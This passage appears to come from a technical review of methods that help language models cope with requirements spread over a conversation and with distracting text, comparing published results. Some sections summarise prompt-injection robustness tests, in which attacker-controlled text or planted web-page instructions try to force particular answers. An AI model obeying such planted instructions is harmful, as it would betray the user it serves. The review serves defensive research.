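Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new chat. They didn't test this on failed conversations, but their published scores put a lower limit on how well it could work.

GPT-4o failed 40.9% of the time in split conversations and 9.1% of the time with the listed prompt. Starting a new chat with the list would therefore fix at least (40.9 − 9.1) / 40.9 = 78% of the failed conversations, even if every task that failed with the list had also failed in the split conversation. The same calculation gives 69% for GPT-4o-mini. The recap fixed only about 43% for GPT-4o and 32% for GPT-4o-mini, so starting a new chat looks clearly better than adding a recap message to the old one.

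This assumes that the consolidated request is as accurate as the researchers' list. If the model writes a wrong guess into the request, the error will carry over into the new chat, so the user should read the request before sending it. The user also has to notice that the first answer was wrong, whereas in the experiment a scoring program checked the answers.

### A second model that rewrites the request

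Liu and colleagues automate the consolidation with a model they call the mediator, which reads the conversation and writes one complete request in the user's voice. The answering model receives only that request. The mediator follows a short set of rules, which another model wrote after comparing failed conversations with the full prompts for the same tasks, using five examples of each kind of task. For example, the mediator must put the user's facts in a logical order and end with the original question.

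| Model | Full prompt | Split conversation | Rewritten by the mediator | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

(The paper gives GPT-5.2's full-prompt average as 92.7, but the model's four task scores average 91.1.) Scores on tool calls improved most, by 40 to 46 points. Scores on database queries reached only 65% to 67%, compared with 92% to 96% with the full prompt.

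The rules seem to matter, because when GPT-4o-mini received a plain summary of the conversation instead, its average score rose by only 1.1 points and its score on database queries fell from 52.5% to 44.9%.

A much simpler method, putting the user's messages into one list, might do even better on these tasks. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 with the listed prompt, about ten points more than with the mediator. The comparison is rough but reasonable, because the model's scores on the full prompt were almost identical in the two studies. The mediator's task was harder, since it worked from the simulated user's wording and its input included the model's wrong answers, while the researchers wrote and checked the list themselves. Still, a program that copies the user's messages into one list is worth trying before adding a mediator.

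Like deleting past replies, both methods fail when the user refers to something the model wrote. The mediator also adds a model call and a delay to every turn, because it has to read the whole conversation and write its request before the model can start to answer.

Liu and colleagues hope that the rules can capture how a particular person expresses themselves. Their test can't show this, because every conversation came from the same kind of simulated user, and the rules may only describe that simulator.

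### Condensing the history

MT-OSC shortens the history before any visible error. In its main setting, a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, compresses the first four turns into one short exchange. It runs in the background after the fourth turn, so the main model still receives the full history at the fifth. From the sixth turn, the main model receives the condensed exchange followed by the more recent turns in full. The second model condenses the history again after every three further turns.

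The condensing prompt contains worked examples of text to keep word for word, text to merge and text to drop. A simple check skips condensation when the user has supplied more than 1,000 tokens over four turns and the model's replies overlap heavily with one another.

By the tenth turn, the history given to the main model is up to 72% shorter. The average reduction was 45% in conversations of six or more turns, on the datasets where the system condensed anything. The background model uses tokens too, so total token use falls only as the conversation gets longer.

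The effect on quality is less certain. Singh and colleagues tested 13 models on conversations of at least six turns. Average accuracy rose from 80% to 83%, and 12 of the models improved. But in their main comparison, which used one model on ten datasets, the change wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.118). Some of the gains also came from very few cases. For example, the score on database queries rose by 2.5 points, but only 6 of the 107 conversations were long enough to condense. The study has no single-prompt baseline, so it doesn't give a recovery rate.

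The benefit was larger when the researchers inserted related but useless messages into the conversations. Across four tasks and six models, average accuracy in these conversations rose from 66.6% to 73.3%.

One result goes against the paper's claim that the method improves or preserves accuracy. On a task where the user supplies a document and then asks ten questions about it, quality ratings fell for all 13 models, from an average of 8.67 out of 10 to 8.01. The condensed history probably left out details that later questions needed.

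### How a summary loses or invents a requirement

Summarising a conversation before the user has finished asking means choosing what to keep without knowing the full request. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, the user asks for a description of a table, highlights certain cells and then sends details about the web page it came from. With the full history, the model mentions the highlighted event, AFC 3. With a condensed history, in which the later messages about the page have displaced the highlighting, it writes only that the table lists events on the page.

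On this captioning task, condensing every long conversation cut the average score from 0.18 to 0.09. The check prevented this loss by blocking all condensation, which also eliminated any saving.

Summaries can also present a model's guess as fact. In another example, the user asks how far Elvis is from his house and says he drove west for five hours. The model doesn't know his speed, so it assumes 60 miles an hour and calculates 300 miles. A plain summary then puts both figures in the user's half of the history, where the model could easily treat them as given in its next reply.

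MT-OSC handles this better, but not perfectly. Its version of the user's message contains only what the user said, but its version of the model's reply states that Elvis drove 300 miles without mentioning that the speed was an assumption. The original conversation at least included that information, so the model could have taken it into account.

### Keeping tangents on separate branches

A user who knows that a question is a side issue can keep it out of the main conversation from the start. In *Context Branching for LLM Conversations*, Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari (2025) borrow branching from version control, which programmers use to try out changes without touching the working code. The user saves the conversation, explores a tangent on a separate branch, and returns to the saved version. They can copy useful messages from the branch back into the main conversation.

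The test used 30 software problems. For each one, a developer described the problem, discussed three unrelated topics, and then asked a follow-up question about the original problem. GPT-4 answered with either the whole conversation or only the relevant part in its context, and it also judged the answers.

Average quality rose from 8.46 to 8.67 out of 10, a gain of 2.5%. Most of the gain came from higher ratings for focus and for use of the earlier discussion. Accuracy rose by only 0.4%, which was not significant. Answers improved in 20 of the 30 scenarios, stayed the same in nine and got worse in one.

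The context shrank by 58.1%, from 31 messages to 13, because the researchers had added 18 distracting messages and the branches removed exactly those 18. In real use, the reduction depends on how much a person digresses. Branching also relies on the user to recognize a tangent in advance and to copy back anything that turns out to matter.

### Compiling a list of instructions

Anand and Chattaraj use an instruction compiler to reorganize prompts that contain too many instructions. Repeating the instructions is unlikely to help, because the model already has them all in one place. The compiler is a single request to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which groups the instructions by type, merges those that overlap and, where two conflict, adds a note about which takes priority. It is not allowed to add or remove instructions. The resulting numbered checklist starts with instructions about reasoning, ends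 with those about format, and includes a direction for the model to verify every item before it finishes.

For lists of 8 to 20 instructions, the follow rate rose by 11.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It did not change reliably for Sonnet 4.6 (−1.2 points, confidence interval −4.7 to +2.2).

Two controls test whether the rewriting itself caused the difference. One pads the original list with extra text, and the other sorts the instructions by category without rewording them. The table shows follow rates, in percent, for lists of 20 instructions.

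| Version of the list | Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.7 | 45.3 | 20.4 |
| Compiled | 56.0 | 50.3 | 32.2 |
| Padded | 48.6 | 48.2 | 21.2 |
| Sorted only | 50.1 | 46.3 | 21.4 |

For GPT-5-mini, neither extra length nor a new order explains the gain. But neither control, as described, includes the compiler's final instruction to verify every item, so that sentence could account for some of the gain. Anand and Chattaraj also acknowledge that they didn't compare the compiler with a prompt written by a competent person.

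The compiled list also scored higher than both controls for Sonnet 4.6, but all three altered versions scored below the original.

With the compiler, GPT-5-mini followed about six of the 20 instructions instead of four. That is roughly a sixth of what it lost between one instruction and 20, and Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered about a tenth. The researchers had predicted that the compiler would recover at least half. It cannot recover all of the loss, because no rewording lets a response satisfy two contradictory instructions.

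In a smaller test on nine models from three developers, the compiler generally helped weak models most. With 20 instructions, Claude Haiku gained 9 points and Claude Opus lost 2, while GPT-5.5 gained 4 and Gemini Pro lost 1. These are from a single run, so the small differences may be noise. The overhead is low in any case, since a developer compiles a system prompt once and reuses the result for every request.

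### Filtering out distracting text

Another approach is to remove misleading or irrelevant text before the model answers. In 2023, Weston and Sukhbaatar proposed System 2 Attention, in which a model rewrites its context to keep only the relevant parts and then answers from the rewritten version. According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), System 2 Attention beat ordinary prompting on factual questions, math problems and longer writing when the context included opinions or irrelevant information.

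In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) tested the method on medical exam questions with one added sentence that hints at a wrong option. In one question, the correct answer is smudge cells, a type of blood cell. When the added sentence says the patient's aunt has a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers, Llama 3.1 8B switches its answer to teardrop cells. The table shows accuracy in percent.

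| Model | No distractor | With distractor | Told to ignore irrelevant text | Context rewritten | Recovery rate from rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7 | 40.7 | 40.5 | 55.7 | 71% |
| Llama 3 Meerkat 8B | 63.0 | 37.7 | 37.6 | 45.8 | 32% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.4 | 33.7 | 33.2 | 36.5 | 9% |

The instruction to ignore irrelevant text did not help. Rewriting the prompt helped all three models, but the gain was at most 0.9 points when the rewrite kept the distracting sentence. A basic weakness of the method is that the model that has to remove the distraction is the same one that is distracted by it. Recognizing the distraction may not be enough either. One of Llama's written-out answers described the parrot as a red herring but still used it as a clue.

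The researchers chose the added sentences to mislead, so these losses are larger than ordinary stray remarks would cause. On a milder set of distractors, rewriting raised scores by 4.0 to 5.6 points. Scores on questions without a distractor changed little (−0.6 to +0.9 points).

Rewriting raised the time per question from about 0.04 seconds to between 3 and 4 seconds. The relative increase is so large because the models otherwise produced only an option letter. It would be much smaller for a model that already writes a long answer.

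A variant that has the model identify irrelevant statements before reasoning took three to five times as long as plain reasoning and was less accurate, by 0.7 to 5.5 points with distractors and 0.7 to 8.0 points without them. The model may have excluded evidence needed for the answer.

Lee and colleagues also found little benefit from prompt-based defences. They tried a prompt format meant to help models find relevant passages, using three models and three kinds of distracting text. The average score, a harmonic mean, changed by between −6% and +3% in seven of the nine combinations and fell by 27% in another. In the last it more than doubled, from 6.3 to 14.4, but the arithmetic mean rose by only about 24%. Three more elaborate systems, which revise the prompt or keep notes for the model, didn't noticeably help. They removed only some of the distracting text and sometimes discarded information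 the task required.

### When a defence does harm

Developers often respond to a failure by adding another rule to the prompt. *Non-Monotonicity and Catastrophic Risk of Prompt Interventions in Adversarial LLM Control* (ICLR 2026) studied this habit in a contest where participants wrote prompts to attack or defend a model. It covers more than 1,000 cases in which someone lengthened a prompt, across 29,084 matches and 247 participants. The median change in score was zero, but between 11% and 17% of the additions preceded a severe collapse, and the worst cases lost more than half of their potential score.

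Harm varied irregularly with length. Moderate additions to attacking prompts did less damage than small ones, but very large additions did much more. Among defending prompts, those of medium length had the worst outcomes after an addition.

A median of zero is a poor result for the effort of writing more rules, but these figures don't prove that the extra text caused the collapses. Contestants probably changed their prompts when they were losing, and their opponents were changing theirs too. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to know how often scores collapsed when a prompt stayed the same. The contest also rewarded attack and defence rather than good answers to ordinary requests.

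Simple arithmetic shows how a defence that fixes many errors can still lower accuracy. Let w be the share of answers that are wrong without it, r the share of those that it corrects, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = w × r − (1 − w) × b

Li and colleagues found that replacing past replies corrected 51% of wrong answers and spoiled 15% of right ones. If those rates held everywhere, the edit would raise accuracy by 18 points for a model that is wrong half the time and lower it by 8 points for one that is wrong a tenth of the time. It would break even at an error rate of about 23%.

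A defence applied only when the system expects a failure may not help, even if the predictions are accurate. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) used a critic model that interrupts an agent when it predicts that the agent will fail. Given one failing run and one successful run, the critic would rate the failing one as riskier 94% of the time. Its interventions still lowered one model's success rate by 26 points and barely affected another's. An interruption can cause a run to fail when it would have succeeded, and a correct warning doesn't help if the agent can't act on it. Developers therefore need to test a defence on tasks their model already solves as well as on those it fails.

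## Defences that change the model or its reasoning

A model that gets lost when requirements are spread across a conversation usually answers correctly when given the same requirements as a list. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, conclude that the model already has the ability it needs and can act as its own teacher. They first tried to elicit this ability without training, using five open models. Two methods told the model to wait until it had everything it needed, and two used a judge to decide whether it could answer yet. Accuracy fell in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and method, in one case from 44.7% to 4.4%.

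### Learning to wait

The first of the two training stages is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example replies. The researchers took school math problems that were not in the test and split each into three to eight pieces, using the procedure from the split-conversation test. They then built a conversation around each problem for the model to imitate.

In these conversations, the assistant doesn't attempt an answer until the last reply. GPT-4o-mini wrote the replies before it in many different styles, so that the model wouldn't just memorize one phrase. The first ones say only that more information is needed, and later ones may ask for a particular detail. The researchers kept such a question only if GPT-4o-mini judged that the detail was missing and necessary. The last reply is normally one of the model's own correct answers to the listed prompt, so the model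 doesn't have to copy another model's way of solving problems.

### Matching the listed-prompt answer

After the first stage, models tended to keep waiting even when they had all the pieces. The second stage trains the final answer more directly, using two copies of the same model. The original copy reads the listed prompt and writes an answer. The copy in training reads the split conversation, including the replies it has just written to earlier turns. The researchers then run both copies over the original's answer and compare the probabilities they give to the next token at each position.

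If the answer has n tokens, p_t is the original's set of probabilities at position t, and q_t is the set from the copy in training, then the loss is

L = (1/n) Σ_t JS(p_t, q_t)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It compares each set with their average, m = (p + q) / 2:

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ_i p_i log(p_i / m_i) + ½ Σ_i q_i log(q_i / m_i)

The loss is the divergence between the two copies' token probabilities, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Suppose the next token is the number of hours in the snowball problem. The original gives "5" a probability of 0.9 and "3" a probability of 0.1, while the copy in training gives each 0.5. The divergence for this token is about 0.10. It would be 0 if the probabilities were identical and 0.69 if no token had a nonzero probability in both copies.

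Training moves the second copy's probabilities towards the original's, adjusting only a small set of added weights. This is a form of consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way to different versions of a prompt. The training can pass on the model's mistakes as well as its successes, so the score on the listed prompt is roughly the highest it can achieve.

### How much the training recovered

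The recovery rate here uses the untrained model's score on the listed prompt as the original score. For Qwen2.5 7B on math, it is (78.7 − 58.9) / (85.0 − 58.9) = 19.8 / 26.1, or 76%. The table shows percent accuracy before and after training, on 103 test problems with ten runs each.

| Model | Listed prompt | Split conversation | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 → 52.6 | 39.2 → 60.4 | 100% |
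| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 → 72.3 | 44.7 → 71.7 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 → 82.6 | 58.9 → 78.7 | 76% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 → 77.8 | 54.4 → 77.1 | 82% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 → 88.0 | 61.2 → 82.4 | 75% |

The paper's main result is that the trained models reach 92% to 100% of single-turn performance. This figure is the trained model's score in split conversations divided by the untrained model's score on the listed prompt. For Qwen2.5 7B, it is 93%, which looks better than the recovery rate partly because the untrained model was already at 69% rather than zero.

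These gains are still large, well beyond what chance could explain. The models didn't simply get better at math, because their scores on single prompts stayed about the same or fell. The smallest model had 100% recovery, but it also had the largest fall, 7.6 points on the listed prompt.

In experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, the first stage alone raised the model's split score from 44.7% to 55.6%. Adding the second stage raised it to 60.0% when the earlier replies came from a fixed collection and to 71.7% when the model wrote them itself, so practising on its own conversations mattered a great deal. Help from GPT-4o-mini mattered much less, since accuracy was only 1.6 points lower when Llama wrote the waiting replies for its own training.

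Some of the improvement came from answering more often at the end, rather than from waiting at the start. Llama 3.1 8B did not attempt an answer after the last piece in 22.2% of conversations before training and 3.3% after. If it solved the newly answered conversations at its listed-prompt rate, they would account for about 13 of the 27 points it gained. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share without an attempt fell only from 5.0% to 0.9%, so most of its gain must have another source. Conversations also became 17% to 33% shorter for four of the five models, mainly because the models stopped writing long answers based on guesses.

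### Other tasks and other users

The researchers then adapted the trained models to database queries and tool calls, using 45 to 201 examples per task and at most six hours on one A100 processor. Average accuracy in split conversations rose from 33% to 65% on database queries and from 37% to 80% on tool calls. Both are slightly above the original models' averages of 63% and 80% on the listed prompt.

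These results overstate how well the skill transfers, because the extra examples also taught the models the answer format. Phi-4 scored 89.0% on split tool calls after training, but before training it scored only 67.3% even with the original listed prompt. Chen and colleagues explain that the untrained model often broke the strict format. Giving an untrained model the same extra examples would show how much of the gain came from the earlier training.

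The main limit is the simulated user, who cooperates throughout and never changes goal or topic. A model that has learned to collect facts for one final answer might do worse when the user moves on to something else. In a small test on 20 problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.5% when the user first gave false values and later corrected them, compared with 71.0% without the false values. The small drop is encouraging, but correcting a number is a much simpler change than replacing the goal. All five models are also small and date from 2024.

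### Rewarding correct answers and waiting

Reinforcement learning lets a model try different responses and makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the only reward is for a correct answer, training doesn't penalize early guesses. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore also rewards the model for recognizing that it can't answer yet.

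During training, the model goes through whole conversations. In nine out of ten, it receives every piece of the problem and gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct. In the rest, the researchers withhold some pieces, and the model gets the reward for declining to answer. Training begins with complete problems, then moves to problems split into two pieces and gradually up to five. The model advances when its average reward reaches 80% of what it earned on complete problems.

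Both studies tested Qwen2.5 7B on the same kinds of task, so their results are roughly comparable. The table shows percentage accuracy in split conversations.

| Task | *Found in Conversation* | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 58.9 → 78.7 | 59.8 → 79.2 |
| Database queries | 39.7 → 70.9 | 38.5 → 65.4 |
| Tool calls | 42.4 → 85.0 | 35.0 → 49.3 |

The two methods do almost equally well on math. On the other tasks, *Found in Conversation* had the advantage of extra examples. Li and colleagues trained only on math and Python code, so their gain on database queries is better evidence that the skill transfers, though their small gain on tool calls shows that it doesn't always. Averaged over math, database queries, tool calls and Python code, their method recovered half of the loss for Qwen2.5 7B, a third for Qwen3 8B and 28% for Qwen3 1.7B.

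If too many training conversations reward waiting, the model loses accuracy because it learns to decline nearly everything. Before training, Qwen3 1.7B kept 59% of its listed-prompt accuracy in split conversations and recognized 23% of the cases it couldn't answer yet. Training with no conversations that rewarded waiting changed these figures to 64% and 17%. When such conversations made up 10% of the training data, the figures were 72% and 68%. At 50%, the model recognized 93% of the unanswerable cases but kept only 27% of its accuracy.

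*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) combines this approach with learning from single-prompt answers. The model receives one reward for a correct final answer and another that depends on how likely the original model would be to write the same reply if it had the whole request in one message. The second reward gives the model some guidance on how to reach an answer.

### Training on ordinary conversations

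Graf and colleagues also used training to reduce the milder degradation they had found when each message is a complete request. They took single requests from an existing training set and added one to seven turns before each, containing either paraphrases of the request or related questions. After fine-tuning on 10,000 of these conversations, Olmo 3 7B's multi-turn replies beat its own single-turn replies in 42.9% of comparisons, up from 30.1%.

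A model can also improve on this measure if its single-turn replies get worse. That isn't the main explanation here, because the fine-tuned model's win rate against GPT-4's replies also rose, from 10.0% to 24.1%. But fine-tuning lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test from 81.3% to 76.7%, and on a general-knowledge test from 66.7% to 61.4%.

Preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, mostly avoided this drawback. Adding 20,000 conversations to the usual preference data raised the win rate against single-turn replies from 35.0% to 44.2% and hardly changed the other two scores.

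### Training against distracting text

Lee and colleagues built a training set with the same three kinds of distractor as their benchmark. They compared three training methods: fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, and reinforcement learning that also rewards reasoning that identifies the useful information. The table shows the arithmetic mean of Qwen3 4B's published scores on the 11 benchmarks with distractors present.

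| Training | Random document | Unrelated chat | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 43.0 | 34.4 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 31.9 | 25.9 | 25.2 |
| Reward for correct answers | 47.7 | 45.0 | 40.8 |
| Extra reward for finding useful information | 51.0 | 47.5 | 42.9 |

Fine-tuning made the model much worse, which the researchers attribute to forgetting earlier skills. Rodionov and colleagues also found that targeted fine-tuning did little to make reasoning models more robust to irrelevant text. The extra reward helped with every kind of distractor, though less than the paper reports. The largest published gain for Qwen3 4B is 55%, for random documents, where the harmonic mean reportedly rises from 35.7 to 55.5. The harmonic mean calculated from the individual scores is 44.7, a gain of 25%.

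The training and test distractors came from different sources, so the model couldn't have memorized the test distractors. But both sets contained the same three kinds of distractor, so the gains don't show that the model would resist a new kind.

### Adversarial training and unseen attacks

Adversarial training takes this approach further by training on the most harmful changes it can find. Ordinary training chooses the model f that minimizes the average loss on inputs x with correct answers y. If T is a set of changes that leave the correct answer the same, adversarial training minimizes the average of the worst loss over T:

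minimize over f: average of [ max over t in T of loss( f(t(x)), y ) ]

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) identifies two main drawbacks of adversarial training: it takes a lot of computation, and the developer has to know in advance the set of changes attackers might make to the input. Attackers can look for a change outside that set, so developers end up fixing one attack at a time.

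The best results they cite are for images. In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained a large classifier this way on about five billion examples. It correctly labelled 83.9% of ordinary images, and 71% under an attack that could alter each pixel only slightly. Neither figure measures its accuracy against other kinds of change.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) suggests that adversarial training and extra reasoning can reinforce each other. It hypothesizes that reasoning adds more robustness when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. In its tests, models that were already robust gained more from reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, extra reasoning would help least against the unfamiliar attacks that adversarial training also handles badly.

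Planted instructions raise another problem, because the model has to know whose instructions to follow. Developers can train it to rank instructions by source, so that the user's request outranks a sentence on a web page. Zaremba and colleagues write that resisting attacks requires, among other things, the ability to separate data from instructions and to tell apart instructions of different rank. They say their experiments on reasoning don't address that ability, so extra reasoning is not a substitute for teaching it.

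### When more reasoning helps

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks better when they reason for longer. In one test, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. For a given strength of attack, the attacker's success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

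The attack's success rate didn't always decline steadily. When the target was seven times the correct answer, a little more reasoning sometimes made the attack more successful, probably because the model had to calculate the correct answer before multiplying it.

A more realistic test gave the model a factual question and a web page with the answer, along with planted instructions to output a particular word. In most settings, extra reasoning reduced the success rate of these instructions to zero. This doesn't show that the model then answered the question correctly. Some attacks are also designed to make a model reason less, and o1-mini was much more vulnerable to these than o1-preview.

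Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in open models. They cut off the reasoning at a fixed length or added the word "Wait" to prolong it. QwQ-32B ignored instructions planted in a document about 35% of the time with a limit of 100 tokens, and about 75% of the time with 16,000. The prompt told the model not to follow instructions in the document, and Wu and colleagues think longer reasoning helped mainly by giving the model more chance to apply that rule.

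The result reverses when the reasoning itself has to be free of the planted instructions. On that measure, a 14B model's success rate fell from about 90% to below 20% as the token limit rose from 100 to 16,000. Some increase in failures is almost inevitable. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing unwanted material, the chance of it appearing at least once is about 1% in 100 tokens and 80% in 16,000. Such material in the reasoning matters little if the user sees only a correct final answer, but it could matter if the model uses software tools while it reasons.

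### When more reasoning adds distraction

Longer reasoning can also lead a model to use information it should ignore. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) used trivial questions whose answer was always two, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. It added up to five distractors between the statement and the question, either claims about probability or pieces of Python code.

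With the mathematical distractors, Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length. With Python code as the distractor, it fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 was more stable with the mathematical distractors, and longer reasoning improved its accuracy with the Python code. Judging by their written reasoning, the other models failed because they considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractors and tried to use everything in the prompt.

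Claude Opus 4's results are stronger evidence than DeepSeek-R1's that longer reasoning causes errors, because its accuracy fell both when Gema and colleagues set the amount of reasoning and when they let it vary. With five mathematical distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 70% on its shortest responses to the same questions and 30% on its longest, but the model may have reasoned for longer because it was already confused. This drop did not appear when they set the amount of reasoning.

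Lee and colleagues report that accuracy declined with longer reasoning when their distractors were present. Longer reasoning did not have this effect on several standard arithmetic tests, including GSM-IC, which contains irrelevant sentences.

Differences in the instructions may explain much of the disagreement. In the tests where reasoning helped most, the prompt said which text to ignore, so the model could use the extra time to apply a clear rule. In the fruit questions, the model had to work out for itself that the mathematics was irrelevant.

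The effect of reasoning also depends on the kind of model. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested resistance to distracting instructions in the Qwen3 family. Turning on reasoning made dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, less resistant at sizes up to about 32 billion parameters. It made three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, more resistant. One of these had 30 billion parameters in total, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

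*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that irrelevant text changed a model's answers less often when the model used more reasoning effort, but still changed some. Ordinary training doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. During OLMo 3 7B's later training stages, its accuracy sometimes rose while its answers became more sensitive to irrelevant text.

### Lower temperature

Laban and colleagues found that lowering the temperature reduces unreliability much more for single prompts than for split conversations. The table shows unreliability in points.

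| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, model at temperature 1 | 16.0 | 17.8 |
| Full prompt, model at 0 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Split conversation, model and user at 1 | 49.8 | 41.0 |
| Split conversation, model at 0, user at 1 | 51.0 | 31.8 |
| Split conversation, model and user at 0 | 30.5 | 29.7 |

About 30 points of unreliability remained even with both temperatures at zero, because in practice models aren't perfectly deterministic at that setting.

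The fourth row is the most relevant to developers, who can lower the model's temperature but can't control how users phrase their messages. It shows a moderate improvement for GPT-4o and none for GPT-4o-mini. A model can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate, because it can give the same wrong answer every time.

### Steering the activations

Another defence changes the model's activations as it reads the prompt. Gupta and colleagues started from the version of their Extraneous Load Score that predicts lost accuracy. They looked for a direction in the activations along which the predicted loss rises, then reduced the part of each activation that points that way. If h is the list of activations for one token in one layer, and w is the direction, with length 1, the change is

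h′ = h + α (h · w) w, with α below 0

For example, if h · w is 4 and α is −0.25, the part of h along w shrinks from 4 to 3. The method then rescales h to its original length. It does this at three middle and later layers of the network, without changing the prompt or the model's weights.

The researchers tested Qwen3 14B and 32B on questions about legal contracts and scientific papers, with extra distractors, similar distractors or a secondary task. Across the 12 combinations, the average score on a 100-point measure of word overlap rose by 0.42 points. A random direction changed it by −0.03, and two established steering methods changed it by +0.05 and −0.17.

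The average gain is probably real, but only one of the 12 results, a gain of 1.76 points for the 32B model on contracts with similar distractors, exceeded twice its standard error. The average gain is also far smaller than the loss steering is meant to reverse. In the same paper's tests of four models, adding distractors lowered scores by 27 points on the contracts and 22 on the scientific papers. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, so people who use a model through a commercial service generally can't apply it.
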